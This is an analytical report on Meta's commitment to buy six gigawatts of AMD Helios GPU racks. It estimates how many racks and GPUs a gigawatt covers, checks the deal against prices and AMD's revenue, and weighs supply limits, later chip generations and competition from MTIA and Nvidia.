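Meta committed to buying a gigawatt of hardware, but neither Meta nor AMD has said how many chips that is. Based on the estimated power draw of a standard Helios rack, a gigawatt is about 4,080 racks, with about 294,000 GPUs in total. Racks with Meta's smaller GPU should each draw less power, so a gigawatt would include more of them.

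Meta had its first Helios racks online by early November 2026. AMD did not say how many, but its revenue suggests that all its customers together had received only a small fraction of a gigawatt.

### What the gigawatt measures

A gigawatt could mean the power of the GPUs alone, of complete racks, or of a whole data center including its cooling. In the title of the February press release, AMD wrote "6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs", which taken literally would mean the GPUs alone. Neither AMD nor Meta appears to have published a definition.

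AMD and Meta presumably agreed in private on how to measure a gigawatt, because the first part of Meta's share warrant vests once AMD has shipped one. The power of complete racks would be the most practical measure, because AMD ships hardware and doesn't control how much power Meta's buildings use for cooling.

### A gigawatt of standard racks

A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kW depending on its workload, according to StorageReview. An operator has to provide enough power for the busiest moments, so the higher figure is the safer one to use:

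- 1,000,000 kW ÷ 245 kW ≈ 4,080 racks
- 4,080 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ 294,000 GPUs
- 4,080 racks × 31.1 TB ≈ 127,000 TB of HBM4, or 127 petabytes (PB)

A gigawatt would supply about 4,440 racks if they never drew more than 225 kW each. For comparison, TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* mentions an Oracle deal for 50,000 AMD GPUs, which would need about 170 megawatts in Helios racks, a sixth of Meta's first gigawatt.

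A data center also needs power for cooling and loses some in transformers and other electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the power entering the site divided by the power reaching the computers. In July, AMD and the equipment maker Schneider Electric published a data center design for Helios with a PUE as low as 1.12, according to Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026). At that ratio, a site that takes in a gigawatt has 893 megawatts for computers.

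Some of that power goes to the site's storage, network switches and ordinary servers. If these take 10%, 804 megawatts are left for Helios racks, enough for about 3,280. The 10% is a guess, and 1.12 is the design's best case, so a real site might hold fewer.

The power of the GPUs alone is harder to estimate, since AMD gives no power figure in its MI455X specifications. If the GPUs use three quarters of a rack's power, each draws about 2.6 kW. A gigawatt of GPUs would then fill 5,440 racks, which would draw 1.33 gigawatts in total.

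| What the gigawatt covers | Racks | GPUs | HBM4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs alone | 5,440 | 392,000 | 169 PB |
| Complete racks | 4,080 | 294,000 | 127 PB |
| Data center with cooling and other computers | 3,280 | 236,000 | 102 PB |

The definition matters a lot to both companies. Meta would get two thirds more GPUs under the most generous definition than under the strictest.

### A gigawatt of Meta's racks

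Neither AMD nor any analyst cited so far has given the power draw of Meta's custom GPU. It has half the compute dies and half the memory stacks of an MI455X, so it should draw roughly half as much power. But the rack's CPUs and switches would draw the same amount as in a rack of MI455Xs, so the whole rack's power would fall by less than half.

A plausible range comes from varying two assumptions:

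- **Low estimate:** GPUs use 80% of a standard rack's power, and the smaller GPU draws half as much as the standard one. The rack then draws 49 + 98 = 147 kW.
- **High estimate:** GPUs use 65% of the power, and the smaller GPU draws 65% as much as the standard one, because it keeps all its links and runs at a higher clock speed. The rack then draws 86 + 104 = 190 kW.

The table uses 150 and 190 kW as the power of a complete rack and assumes 72 custom GPUs per rack, with 144 GB of memory each.

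| In one gigawatt | Standard racks, 245 kW | Meta's racks, 190 kW | Meta's racks, 150 kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks | 4,080 | 5,260 | 6,670 |
| GPUs | 294,000 | 379,000 | 480,000 |
| Host CPUs | 73,000 | 95,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM4 | 127 PB | 55 PB | 69 PB |
| Peak FP4 | 11,800 exaFLOPS | 7,600 exaFLOPS | 9,700 exaFLOPS |

For the same power, Meta would get 29% to 63% more GPUs and host CPUs than with standard racks. But it would get about half the memory and 18% to 36% less peak arithmetic, because more of the power would go to CPUs and switches.

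This is a fairer test of the custom GPU than comparing one rack with another, because power limits Meta's data centers more than floor space does. For LLMs, the smaller GPU looks like a poor use of a gigawatt. For recommendation models, it could be reasonable if Meta would otherwise use some of that power for separate CPU servers.

### Checking the estimate against prices

Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, valued the hardware at "significant double digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt. In a headline, TechRadar called the rack that AMD exhibited in October 2025 a $3 million machine. By July 2026, Futurum Group estimated the price at $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, which AMD has not confirmed, according to eWeek's *AMD Takes On Nvidia With Helios AI Platform*.

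| Price of one rack | 4,080 racks | 3,280 racks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | $12.2 billion | $9.8 billion |
| $5 million | $20.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| $5.5 million | $22.4 billion | $18.0 billion |

The newer prices fit Hu's description of "significant double digit billions" better, since $10 billion only just reaches double digits. Memory costs may explain part of the increase. Lisa Su told analysts in November that higher memory and component costs were hurting PC sales, and a standard Helios rack contains 31 TB of the most expensive kind of memory. The two estimates might also include different equipment.

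Hu was describing AMD's revenue, while the rack prices are estimates of what a buyer pays. AMD doesn't sell complete Helios racks itself. A buyer's payment also covers Broadcom's switch chips, the frame, the cables and the server maker's profit, so AMD's revenue per rack is probably lower than the price. Neither figure includes the building or its power supply.

Each of Meta's racks would cost less, but a gigawatt would contain more of them. At the $2.94 million estimated earlier for a rack of half-size GPUs, 5,260 to 6,670 racks would cost $15.5 billion to $19.6 billion. That is too close to the cost of standard racks to tell from Hu's remark which GPU Meta is buying.

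AMD's forecast for 2027 provides another check. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) reports that Su expects revenue to grow by more than 80%, with data center chips making up about 80% of that year's revenue. AMD's revenue for 2026 is about $52 billion, counting three reported quarters and its forecast for the fourth. Growth of 80% would bring the total to $94 billion in 2027, including $75 billion from data centers.

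AMD and its customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027. If all the data center revenue came from those deployments, it would be $25 billion per gigawatt, but AMD also sells many server CPUs separately. If those account for a third to a half of the revenue, the deployments bring in $12.5 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. That range fits Hu's description and a rack price of around $5 million, of which AMD receives only a part.

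At $20 billion, a gigawatt of racks would equal about a seventh of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to spend on all capital projects in 2026.

### From full production to the first racks

Su announced on July 23, 2026, that Helios was "in full production" and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Meta already had early access. 蕃新聞 reported that Meta's engineers had tested the hardware and software with AMD's engineers. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* describes Meta as validating the system for future deployments.

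In its August 4 results, AMD listed Meta among the companies deploying Helios. Shipments were not due until September, so this wording was premature, and Meta was probably still only testing at that point.

On October 27, AMD announced that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them. AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future" but gave no date or number of systems, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026).

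A week later, on November 3, Su told analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. According to Kovar, Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as customers with their first racks online. She also said that customers were running their latest models on Helios, and that she expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began shipping systems. A rack can be online while still under test, so her account is consistent with the October announcement.

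### How many racks AMD could have shipped

AMD has not published the number of Helios racks it has shipped, but its revenue gives a rough upper limit. Its data center revenue rose by $1.85 billion, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $8.55 billion in the third. If Helios accounted for the whole increase and AMD received $5.25 million per rack, it would have shipped about 350 racks, or 86 megawatts, to all customers combined. The real number was probably lower, because sales of EPYC processors also grew.

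The same method gives an upper limit on deliveries by the end of the year. AMD expects total revenue of $17 billion in the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. If Helios provided all of that growth too, it would bring in about $5.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $7.3 billion over the two quarters. That would pay for about 1,400 racks, or roughly a third of a gigawatt.

AMD could have exceeded this limit if it receives only part of each rack's purchase price, or if sales of older Instinct GPUs fell as Helios replaced them. At $4.2 million per rack, 80% of the assumed price, the two-quarter total would be about 430 megawatts. Even so, AMD is unlikely to have shipped a full gigawatt to all its customers combined by the end of 2026, let alone to Meta.

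### Which GPU Meta's first racks contain

Su's November remark does not settle which GPU is in Meta's first racks, and no other public source shows that they contain the custom MI450.

AMD's October announcement is a better clue. According to Dina, AMD described the Helios systems as already installed but said that Meta "will deploy" a custom GPU. This makes it more likely that the first racks contain standard MI455Xs, but the evidence is weak. Companies often reuse old wording in announcements, and "will deploy" might refer to the large deployment still to come.

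Even if Meta plans to fill the rest of the gigawatt with custom chips, it could use standard racks to test the cooling and the network. It could also use them to adapt its software to the new architecture, since the custom GPU should run almost all of the same code. The companies have not said whether standard racks would count toward the first gigawatt.

### The reported delay

In mid-February, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would make only samples and small numbers of Helios systems in the second half of 2026. It expected mass production to be delayed until the second quarter of 2027, partly because of possible heat problems, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data center business, replied that there was "no significant thermal issue" and that AMD had dealt with that risk long before.

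In July, ABI Research's *Advancing AI 2026*, a note on AMD's launch event, still gave the second half of 2026 for samples and the second quarter of 2027 for mass production, even though Su had just announced full production at that event. ABI Research may have been repeating the February report.

AMD has since met its schedule for first shipments. It sold MI455Xs in the third quarter, and five large customers put racks into operation, which would be surprising if the system had a serious cooling fault. But "full production" and "mass production" have no agreed definitions. AMD probably shipped no more than a few hundred racks in the third quarter, and 3 gigawatts in 2027 would require about 1,000 racks a month. SemiAnalysis could therefore still be right that large volumes will come only in 2027, even if it was wrong about the cooling.

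### What could limit the supply

When AMD and Meta announced their agreement in February, Su warned that shortages could affect the schedule, according to ABI Research's *AMD Expands Partnership with Meta on 6 GW*. In its August results, AMD listed memory and substrates (the bases it mounts its chips on) among the supplies it might not be able to get. Companies routinely include such warnings, so the list is weak evidence of how serious the shortage was.

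Several parts come from a small number of suppliers. The numbers needed for a gigawatt depend on which GPU Meta uses:

| In one gigawatt of racks | Standard GPUs | Meta's custom GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-nanometer GPU compute dies | 2.4 million | 1.5 to 1.9 million |
| Memory chips in the HBM4 stacks | 42 million | 18 to 23 million |
| Finished GPU packages | 294,000 | 379,000 to 480,000 |
| Broadcom scale-up switch chips | 49,000 | 63,000 to 80,000 |

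AMD has to divide its supply of 2-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the compute dies) between its GPUs and its Venice processors, both of which are in high demand. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). Making more Venice processors would leave fewer wafers for GPUs.

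Nvidia's Rubin also uses HBM4 memory, so AMD has to compete for supply with a much larger buyer. A gigawatt of racks with Meta's custom GPU would need only about half as many memory chips as a gigawatt of standard racks, so AMD could deliver it sooner if memory supply turns out to be the main constraint.

TSMC also has to package the GPUs, which means joining the dies and memory stacks. The MI455X is unusually large, so each one takes up a lot of packaging capacity. Meta's GPU should need a smaller package, but TSMC would have to make more of them.

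Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers. In November she told analysts that AMD had secured the wafers, substrates, packaging and memory it needed and planned to increase supply substantially in 2027. When an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more with more components, she described the work with suppliers and the opportunity to increase supply, but Kovar's account includes no direct answer.

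Meta also needs data centers for the racks. A cluster in the Schneider design holds up to 10.4 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 42 racks. A gigawatt would require about 96 such clusters, each with its own cooling and power equipment.

Meta is building four data center clusters of more than a gigawatt each and plans to nearly double its total capacity in 2026, according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. This capacity must hold Nvidia's GPUs and Meta's own chips as well as AMD's hardware. Because of construction costs, Meta spent $2.1 billion more than it brought in during the third quarter, and it plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares. AMD agreed to buy $1 billion of them, so it is helping to finance one of its customers.

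### The 3 gigawatts planned for 2027

On the November call, an analyst asked whether AMD's customers would have enough money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027. Su replied that AMD had planned the increase with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. She said she had good visibility into the available land and power.

Three gigawatts would be about 12,200 standard racks, with 880,000 GPUs. Several large customers expect to share these racks. Anthropic plans to start deploying its first gigawatt in the first half of the year. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's computing executive, said at the July event that OpenAI expects to deploy Helios "at massive scale" from late 2026 and to accelerate throughout 2027. Microsoft and Oracle are also waiting for racks.

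AMD has not published each customer's share. If Meta and Anthropic each received a full gigawatt in 2027, only one gigawatt would be left for everyone else, including OpenAI. Meta could receive most of its first gigawatt that year, but some of it could easily slip into 2028.

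## The generations planned to 2031

The custom MI450 and its Helios racks account for one of the six gigawatts. For the other five, AMD and Meta have agreed in general terms that Meta will use several later generations of Instinct GPUs and that the companies will coordinate their long-term plans for GPUs, CPUs and racks. They have not published how much of the total each generation will supply.

### Where the 2031 date comes from

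AMD's securities filing gives no delivery schedule for the hardware. The year 2031 appears there only as the expiry date of Meta's share warrant, February 23, 2031. Some press accounts treat 2031 as the year by which Meta will have all the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta AMD deal*, for example, describes shipments "scaling to the full six-gigawatts by 2031". AMD blacked out parts of the warrant agreement attached to the filing, so the companies may have set delivery dates privately.

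The five years in Lisa Su's phrase "6 gigawatts over five years" end in the same month if they began with the agreement. Meta is bound to buy the first gigawatt and is only expected to buy the rest. But to get all the shares, it has to buy all six before the warrant expires, which gives it a reason to hurry.

If Meta received the whole first gigawatt by the end of 2027, which is optimistic, it would have about 38 months to receive the other five, a rate of 1.6 gigawatts per year. That is roughly 540 standard Helios racks a month, more than half of the 1,000 a month that AMD would need to ship to all its customers in 2027.

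### What AMD has named so far

AMD announced two more generations at its July 2026 launch event. The table takes product names from AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) and rack dates from TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*.

| Year | GPUs | Rack | Host CPU | Networking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | MI500 series | Helios 500 | Verano (Zen 6) | Como and Monza |
| 2028 | MI600 series | Helios 600 | Ferrara (Zen 7) | Palma and Levanzo |

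AMD says it will keep to a yearly schedule through 2030. It has named a CPU for that year, Ravenna, with Zen 8 cores, but no GPU after the MI600.

Su gave the first technical details of the MI500 in January 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X*. The MI500 will use a new architecture, CDNA 6, a 2-nanometer manufacturing process and HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4 memory. The MI455X's compute dies are already 2-nanometer, so most of the improvement will have to come from the design, the memory and the amount of silicon in each package. AMD has not published the MI500's memory capacity or speed.

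AMD presumably got the "1,000X" in that headline by comparing a large MI500 system with a much smaller MI300X one. The figure can't describe the peak arithmetic of single chips. The MI300X, from 2023, reaches about 2.6 petaflops in FP8, and a thousand times that, 2,600 petaflops, is close to the FP4 peak of an entire Helios rack with 72 GPUs. In July, Su predicted more vaguely that the MI500 would be the largest generational leap in Instinct history, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

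Helios 500 needs the Verano CPU, which is due in the second half of 2027. If large volumes again come in the year after the first racks, Meta could install Helios 500 in large numbers from 2028 and Helios 600 from 2029. Much of the five gigawatts might therefore be GPUs that AMD has barely described, and some could be hardware it has not named.

### How many GPUs the next rack will join

According to *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026), AMD has said the MI500 will have a larger scale-up network than the MI450, with both copper and optical links. AMD has not announced how many GPUs the network will connect.

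The 256-GPU figure in circulation is a SemiAnalysis projection from September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 GPUs, Verano CPUs* describes a system with 256 GPUs and 64 CPUs, which would keep Helios's ratio of four GPUs to one CPU. AMD may have changed its plans since then, and it has not confirmed that this system is Helios 500.

According to TweakTown's *AMD Instinct MI500 UAL256 Mega Pod should scale up to 256 GPUs*, the system would have two cabinets of compute trays, with a third cabinet between them for 18 switch trays. Each switch tray would hold four chips that can carry 102.4 Tb/s each. The bandwidth per GPU then works out as follows:

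- 18 trays × 4 chips × 102.4 Tb/s ≈ 7,370 Tb/s
- 7,370 Tb/s ÷ 256 GPUs = 28.8 Tb/s, or 3.6 TB/s in each direction

That would be twice the bandwidth of a GPU in today's Helios, if AMD uses all of the switches' capacity.

Connecting several cabinets this way is harder than connecting one. Most of the copper links in Meta's Helios racks reportedly already need retimers, and cables between cabinets would be longer. Optical links can easily cover that distance, but Burke points out that AMD has never shipped this kind in volume.

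A standard Helios rack draws about 3.4 kW per GPU, including the rack's other hardware. At that rate, the system's 256 GPUs would draw about 870 kW, and the real figure could well be higher.

A larger scale-up network would help Meta's LLM developers most. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in most of its layers, so each GPU could hold just one expert per layer. Recommendation teams would gain less, since most of their training jobs fit in one of today's racks.

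### Meta's part in the designs

Su said on the February call that Meta helped define the MI450 early in its development. In its July 2026 article on the partnership, AMD wrote that the joint work was "already informing" the MI500 and the next racks. According to the article, Meta now agrees on requirements with AMD while the chips and systems are still being designed, instead of choosing from finished components. The companies have to settle power, cooling, networking and memory early because a data center takes years to build and is hard to change afterward.

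AMD gave no example of an MI500 feature that exists because of Meta. Meta's most useful contribution is probably its knowledge of which models it runs most, how much memory they need and which parts fail in service.

It is not yet clear whether Meta will get a custom MI500. Su told analysts that "with each generation, we can get even more optimized", according to AMD's transcript, and that she expected customers with large workloads to benefit from more customized GPUs. AMD therefore seems to consider another custom chip likely, but Su did not announce one. Meta may be less keen, because Mark Zuckerberg has reportedly ordered that new systems serve the entire business. A standard MI500 would fit that order better than another chip made for recommendation.

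Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, said in July that Meta would deploy the MI450 "across the board", Fierce Network reports. That could mean for every kind of AI work, which would be a strange plan for the half-size chip, or just that the chips will go into many data centers.

### Meta's own MTIA chips

Meta develops its MTIA chips (short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) with Broadcom. In March 2026 it presented four generations, with a new one due about every six months. These figures come from The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*:

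| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Training recommendation models | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 to 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| 4-bit petaflops | Not listed | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| 8-bit petaflops | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 16-bit petaflops | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
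| Rated power | 800 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,700 W |
| Chips in one scale-up network | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Meta says computing power grows 25-fold from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but this is true only when comparing the MTIA 500's 4-bit speed with the MTIA 300's 8-bit speed. In the same format, the gain is about eightfold.

The MTIA 300 was in production in March, and the MTIA 400 had finished or nearly finished its lab tests. Meta plans to deploy the MTIA 450 widely in early 2027 and the MTIA 500 later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. Meta said the MTIA 450 would have much higher memory bandwidth than leading commercial chips. By the time it arrives, though, the MI455X and Nvidia's Rubin will both have more bandwidth, at 23.3 and 22 TB/s.

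MTIA chips compete directly with AMD's GPUs for work at Meta. Meta has already deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to run inference for posts and ads, and the custom AMD GPU is probably for the same work. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 fit the same chassis and racks, so Meta can install a new generation without changing much else. Its software can also run the same model on MTIA chips and GPUs at once, which makes it easy for Meta to add AMD's GPUs or stop adding them.

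### MTIA beside the custom AMD GPU

The figures for AMD's chip below are the reported 144 GB of memory and the estimates based on half an MI455X.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | Meta's custom AMD GPU (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 9.2 TB/s | 18.4 TB/s | 11.7 TB/s |
| 4-bit petaflops | 12 | 21 | 20.1 |
| 8-bit petaflops | 6 | 7 | 10.1 |
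| 16-bit petaflops | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, each direction | 1.2 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | About 1,400 W |

For generating text with an LLM, the MTIA 450 is clearly better. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB in FP8, so it fits on two MTIA 450s or three of the AMD chips. Either set can read all the weights in about 11 ms, but the two MTIA chips have 171 GB left for users' conversations, compared with 27 GB on the three AMD chips.

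The two chips are more closely matched for recommendation. The MTIA 400 has twice as much memory as AMD's chip and does 16-bit arithmetic 20% faster. AMD's chip has 27% more memory bandwidth and does 8-bit arithmetic 68% faster, which helps if Meta can run its ranking models in that format. Meta could reasonably choose either chip for this work, and it has published no prices or test results that would show which is better.

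The overlap makes the custom GPU look less necessary than it did in February. It might still be worth buying if Meta can't get enough MTIA chips, or if engineers need the flexibility of a GPU for models that change often. AMD's supply would also protect Meta against a delay or design fault in its own chips, but not against a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which all of these chips use.

### Nvidia

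Nvidia remains the obvious supplier for Meta's largest LLMs, given Meta's existing agreement to buy Rubin GPUs and TBD Lab's reported preference for them. AMD will also face a new Nvidia product each year. Burke expects any lead Helios has to last only two or three quarters because Rubin Ultra is due in 2027. Nvidia plans a system with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. The AMD system that SemiAnalysis projects would have more GPUs, but each Rubin Ultra contains four compute chiplets, so the GPU counts don't show which system would be more powerful.

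### Whether Meta will take all six gigawatts

Meta has a strong reason to help AMD remain a rival to Nvidia. Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, writes that the largest buyers "desperately want an alternative" to Nvidia, to hold down its prices and reduce the risk of shortages. He considers AMD's hardware competitive and its published plans trustworthy, now that the company has spent a decade rebuilding the reputation it lost by leaving the data center market. If Meta stopped buying after one gigawatt, it would waste much of its work on AMD's software and racks.

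The share warrant is another reason. At the $600 share price required for the last portion, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, and Tom's Hardware values the whole AMD agreement at about $100 billion. Meta could get most of its money back, but only by going to the full six gigawatts.

This incentive would be weakest if demand for AI fell, which is when AMD would need it most. Meta would want fewer GPUs, and AMD's share price would probably fall too, perhaps below the thresholds. The remaining portions of the warrant would then give Meta little reason to keep buying. ABI Research raised the question of "circular" investment when the deal was announced, and Fierce Network cites the same concern as a reason to treat AMD's market forecasts with caution.

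AMD might also struggle to deliver. OpenAI has an agreement for 6 gigawatts, which Su says does not overlap with Meta's, and Anthropic has one for up to 2. With Meta's, the total is up to 14 gigawatts. At the rate planned for 2027, 3 gigawatts a year, AMD would need more than four and a half years to supply all of that, even if it sold nothing to Microsoft, Oracle or anyone else. It will have to grow well beyond that rate while competing with Nvidia for the same memory.

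Money could also limit Meta, since five more gigawatts of racks would cost around $100 billion at current prices, excluding buildings and power.

Meta will probably buy more than the first gigawatt, because it needs the computing power and can switch to better AMD chips as they appear. Buying all six gigawatts by February 2031 seems less likely than not. AMD would have to deliver two or three new generations on time, and at least one would have to be good enough for Meta's LLM developers to want it, since recommendation systems alone may not use that much hardware. A binding order for MI500s would be the best evidence that Meta intends to buy all six, but neither company has announced one.
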